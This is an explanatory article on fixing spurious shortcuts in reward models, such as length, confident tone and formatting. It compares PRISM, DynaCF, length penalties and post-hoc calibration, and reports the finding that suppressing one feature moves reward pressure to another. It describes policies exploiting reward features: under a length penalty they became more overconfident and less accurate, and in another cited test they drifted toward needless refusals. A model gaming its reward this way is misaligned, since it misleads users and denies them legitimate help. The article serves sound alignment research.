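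PRISM scored 87.8 per cent on RewardBench, against 83.6 per cent for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with the same base and 87.0 per cent for the best competing fix. On RM-Bench it averaged 71.0 per cent, just ahead of a Skywork model at 70.1. It was right on 90.6 per cent of the easy pairs, where style favours the correct answer, but on only 46.9 per cent of the hard pairs, where style favours the wrong one, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Style evidently still misled the model, even though the model's scores barely correlated with the shortcuts the researchers had measured.

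### Checking for shortcuts during training

DynaCF, the method of Liu and colleagues, tests how much the current model relies on surface features. It uses fixed rules to make plainer copies of each winning answer, with the same content but less formatting, padding or stock phrasing. During training, it compares the score gap m for the original pair with the gap m′ when a plain copy replaces the winner:

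sensitivity = average |m − m′| + a penalty for each copy that loses

weight of the pair = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

If the long kettle answer leads by 0.8 with its friendly opening and headings and by 0.3 without them, the sensitivity is 0.5 and the pair counts half as much in the loss. A pair whose winner had no such features keeps its full weight. Training therefore gives relatively more weight to pairs in which surface appeal did not help the winner, without changing any labels.

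The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench for a reward model with four billion parameters.

| When the weights were computed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Once, before training | 88.7% | 72.1% | 38.5% |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 90.0% | 73.2% | 40.2% |
| Throughout training | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |

Weights computed only once did more harm than good, presumably because an untrained model has not yet learned the shortcuts it will later use. This supports testing the model as it learns instead of filtering the dataset beforehand. The gain on hard pairs is large, but it only raises the small model to chance accuracy. An eight-billion-parameter model improved from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent, and its overall score on RewardBench 2 hardly changed.

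DynaCF checks only winning answers, so it can miss a losing answer whose style affects the gap. Liu and colleagues also did not use their reward models to train a policy, and the next problem appears during that training.

### Pressure that moves to another feature

Removing a feature from the score doesn't stop training from pushing the policy toward high scores, and the policy may reach them through another feature. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

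This can happen under the usual training objective. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of only length and confident tone, each measured in standard deviations. In the starting policy's answers, both features are normally distributed with a correlation of ρ. If β is 1, the best policy raises average confidence by 1 + ρ, where the 1 comes from the reward for confidence and the ρ from the reward for length. Now suppose someone removes length from the score.

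| Correlation between length and confidence | Rise in confidence before the repair | Rise after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

In the first row, longer answers tend to hedge more, so the reward for length had limited the rise in confidence. The repair doubles that rise without changing how the score treats confidence. In the last row, the same repair makes the policy less confident. The outcome depends on how the starting policy writes, which no preference dataset records.

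The first row plausibly describes real chatbots. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that language models write longer answers when they are unsure, because they add qualifications, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models give lower scores to hedged answers.

To test whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They trained four policies at each setting, then asked them trivia questions and had them state their confidence in each answer.

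| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on a multiple-choice test | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. At the highest setting, the policy was also much less accurate and slightly more confident. The chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72 to 65 per cent, so confidence became a less reliable sign of correctness. A developer who checked only length and the multiple-choice test would have missed these problems and concluded that the penalty had worked.

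The penalty must have caused the damage, because the runs without it showed none. The evidence that the pressure moved to confidence is weaker. Stated confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the overconfidence comes from the policy being wrong more often. The researchers did not test whether the reward model was pulling the policy towards confident answers. The size of the drop in accuracy is also uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval for the final accuracy runs from 29 to 52 per cent. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

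Penalizing length can also encourage behaviors other than confidence. Lamparth and colleagues report that when another team tested a similar length penalty on three other models, the policies drifted toward needless refusals. A penalty might also encourage agreement with the user. In 14,375 chatbot answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the penalty experiment.

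### Why ordinary checks miss it

Developers usually fit a repair on a fixed set of answers and test it on a similar set. During policy training, however, the policy writes its own answers, and training compares answers to the same question. A repair that works on the test set can therefore fail during policy training.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) fits a smooth curve of score against length across many answers, then subtracts the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's score. This takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 answers. The paper reports consistent improvements in length-adjusted win rates.

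Suppose essay questions draw long answers with high scores, and household questions draw short answers with low ones. Scores then rise with length overall, even if length makes no difference among the answers to any single question. Subtracting the overall trend would penalise the longer of two answers to a question about kettles, even though its length had not raised its score.

Lamparth and colleagues found this kind of failure when they applied the correction to five reward models and had each one choose among 64 answers per question. On general questions, the average size of the overall correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but among answers to the same question it rose from 0.10 to 0.12. For the smallest Skywork model, the correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23, so the model went from slightly favouring longer answers to more strongly favouring shorter ones. On maths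 problems, one model chose a correct answer 67.9 per cent of the time, down from 71.5.

The average changes are small, and the correction improved some models' choices. The researchers also did not tune its settings. Subtracting a direction inside the model did better in their comparison, but three of them had helped develop that method, and it also made one of the five models worse.

They also proved, more generally, that no benchmark that scores a reward model on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that moved the bias or one that overcorrected, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer. All three can produce the same results on that set. The proof keeps the reward model, the repair and the benchmark the same and changes only the starting policy, much as the table with three correlations does.

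Sufficient evidence for a repair comes from training or selecting with the reward model before and after the repair, then measuring the policy's answers for true quality and for every other spurious feature. None of the 30 methods in the survey came with that evidence. Five lowered quality in at least one setting. Twelve, including RRM and Crome, improved the policy but lacked adequate checks on other features. The remaining 13, including PRISM, were not tested for the repair's effect on quality.

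Developers are advised to test a repair on at least two different starting policies and to track length, confidence and sycophancy together. This is sensible, but it can only rule out substitution among those three features. It also requires some measure of true quality, and developers lack a good one for open-ended questions, which is partly why they need a reward model.

### When the longer answer is better

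Even without substitution, removing a feature does harm if people sometimes have good reason to want it. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) examined questions for which annotators favoured the longer answer. According to Lamparth and colleagues' account of the results, balancing the training data by length more than doubled the failure rate on these questions, as did splitting the score into length and quality parts and discarding the length part.

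The policy also got worse. Training with the balanced reward model shortened its answers from an average of 198 tokens to 125. When a GPT-4o judge compared its answers with those of a policy trained with the ordinary reward model, it preferred the first policy's answers in 25 per cent of comparisons and the second's in 45 per cent.

Bu and colleagues' own method keeps the length part of the reward and learns from the data how much it should count for each question. The resulting policy won 37 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary one and lost 28 per cent. Its answers were 228 tokens long, compared with 261 for the ordinary policy. This result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that much of the harm came from applying one rule to every question.

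### Who decides that a feature is spurious

Length is relatively easy to correct for, because nobody wants extra words for their own sake. The friendly opening of the kettle answer is harder, because one of the five voters chose the answer for its tone. Whether a correction overrides that voter's preference depends on who decides which features are spurious.

| Method | Who or what decides | What happens to the friendly opening |
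|---|---|---|
| RRM | A general rule that style is whatever suits any question equally well | It counts for less on every question |
| Crome | The oracle, question by question | It keeps its value if the oracle lists friendliness |
| PRISM | The developer who writes the list | It loses value if tone is on the list |
| DynaCF | Whoever writes the rules for plain copies | The pair counts for less if the rules remove it and the score depends on it |

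The methods can treat the same feature differently. PRISM lists length as a shortcut. In one of Crome's published examples, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and the oracle counts conciseness as part of quality, so it ranks a shorter version of the answer above the original. Either choice may be right for some users. RRM's rule has a different weakness. It treats a person's preference for a warm tone in every answer as an artefact, because that preference does not depend on the question.

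Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the true reward does not depend on it once the other features are known. They accept that preference data alone cannot fully establish this, and that in practice developers declare a feature spurious by setting out to remove it. Their tests can show whether the repair shifted the problem to other features, but not whether calling the feature spurious was fair to the people who liked it.

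Letting raters' votes decide how much a feature should count, as Bu and colleagues do for length, avoids imposing the developer's taste. But these are the same votes that led to the shortcut. Some people may choose the friendly kettle answer because they enjoy the tone, and others because the tone makes the claim about rust sound believable. Both kinds of vote would increase the weight given to friendliness equally.
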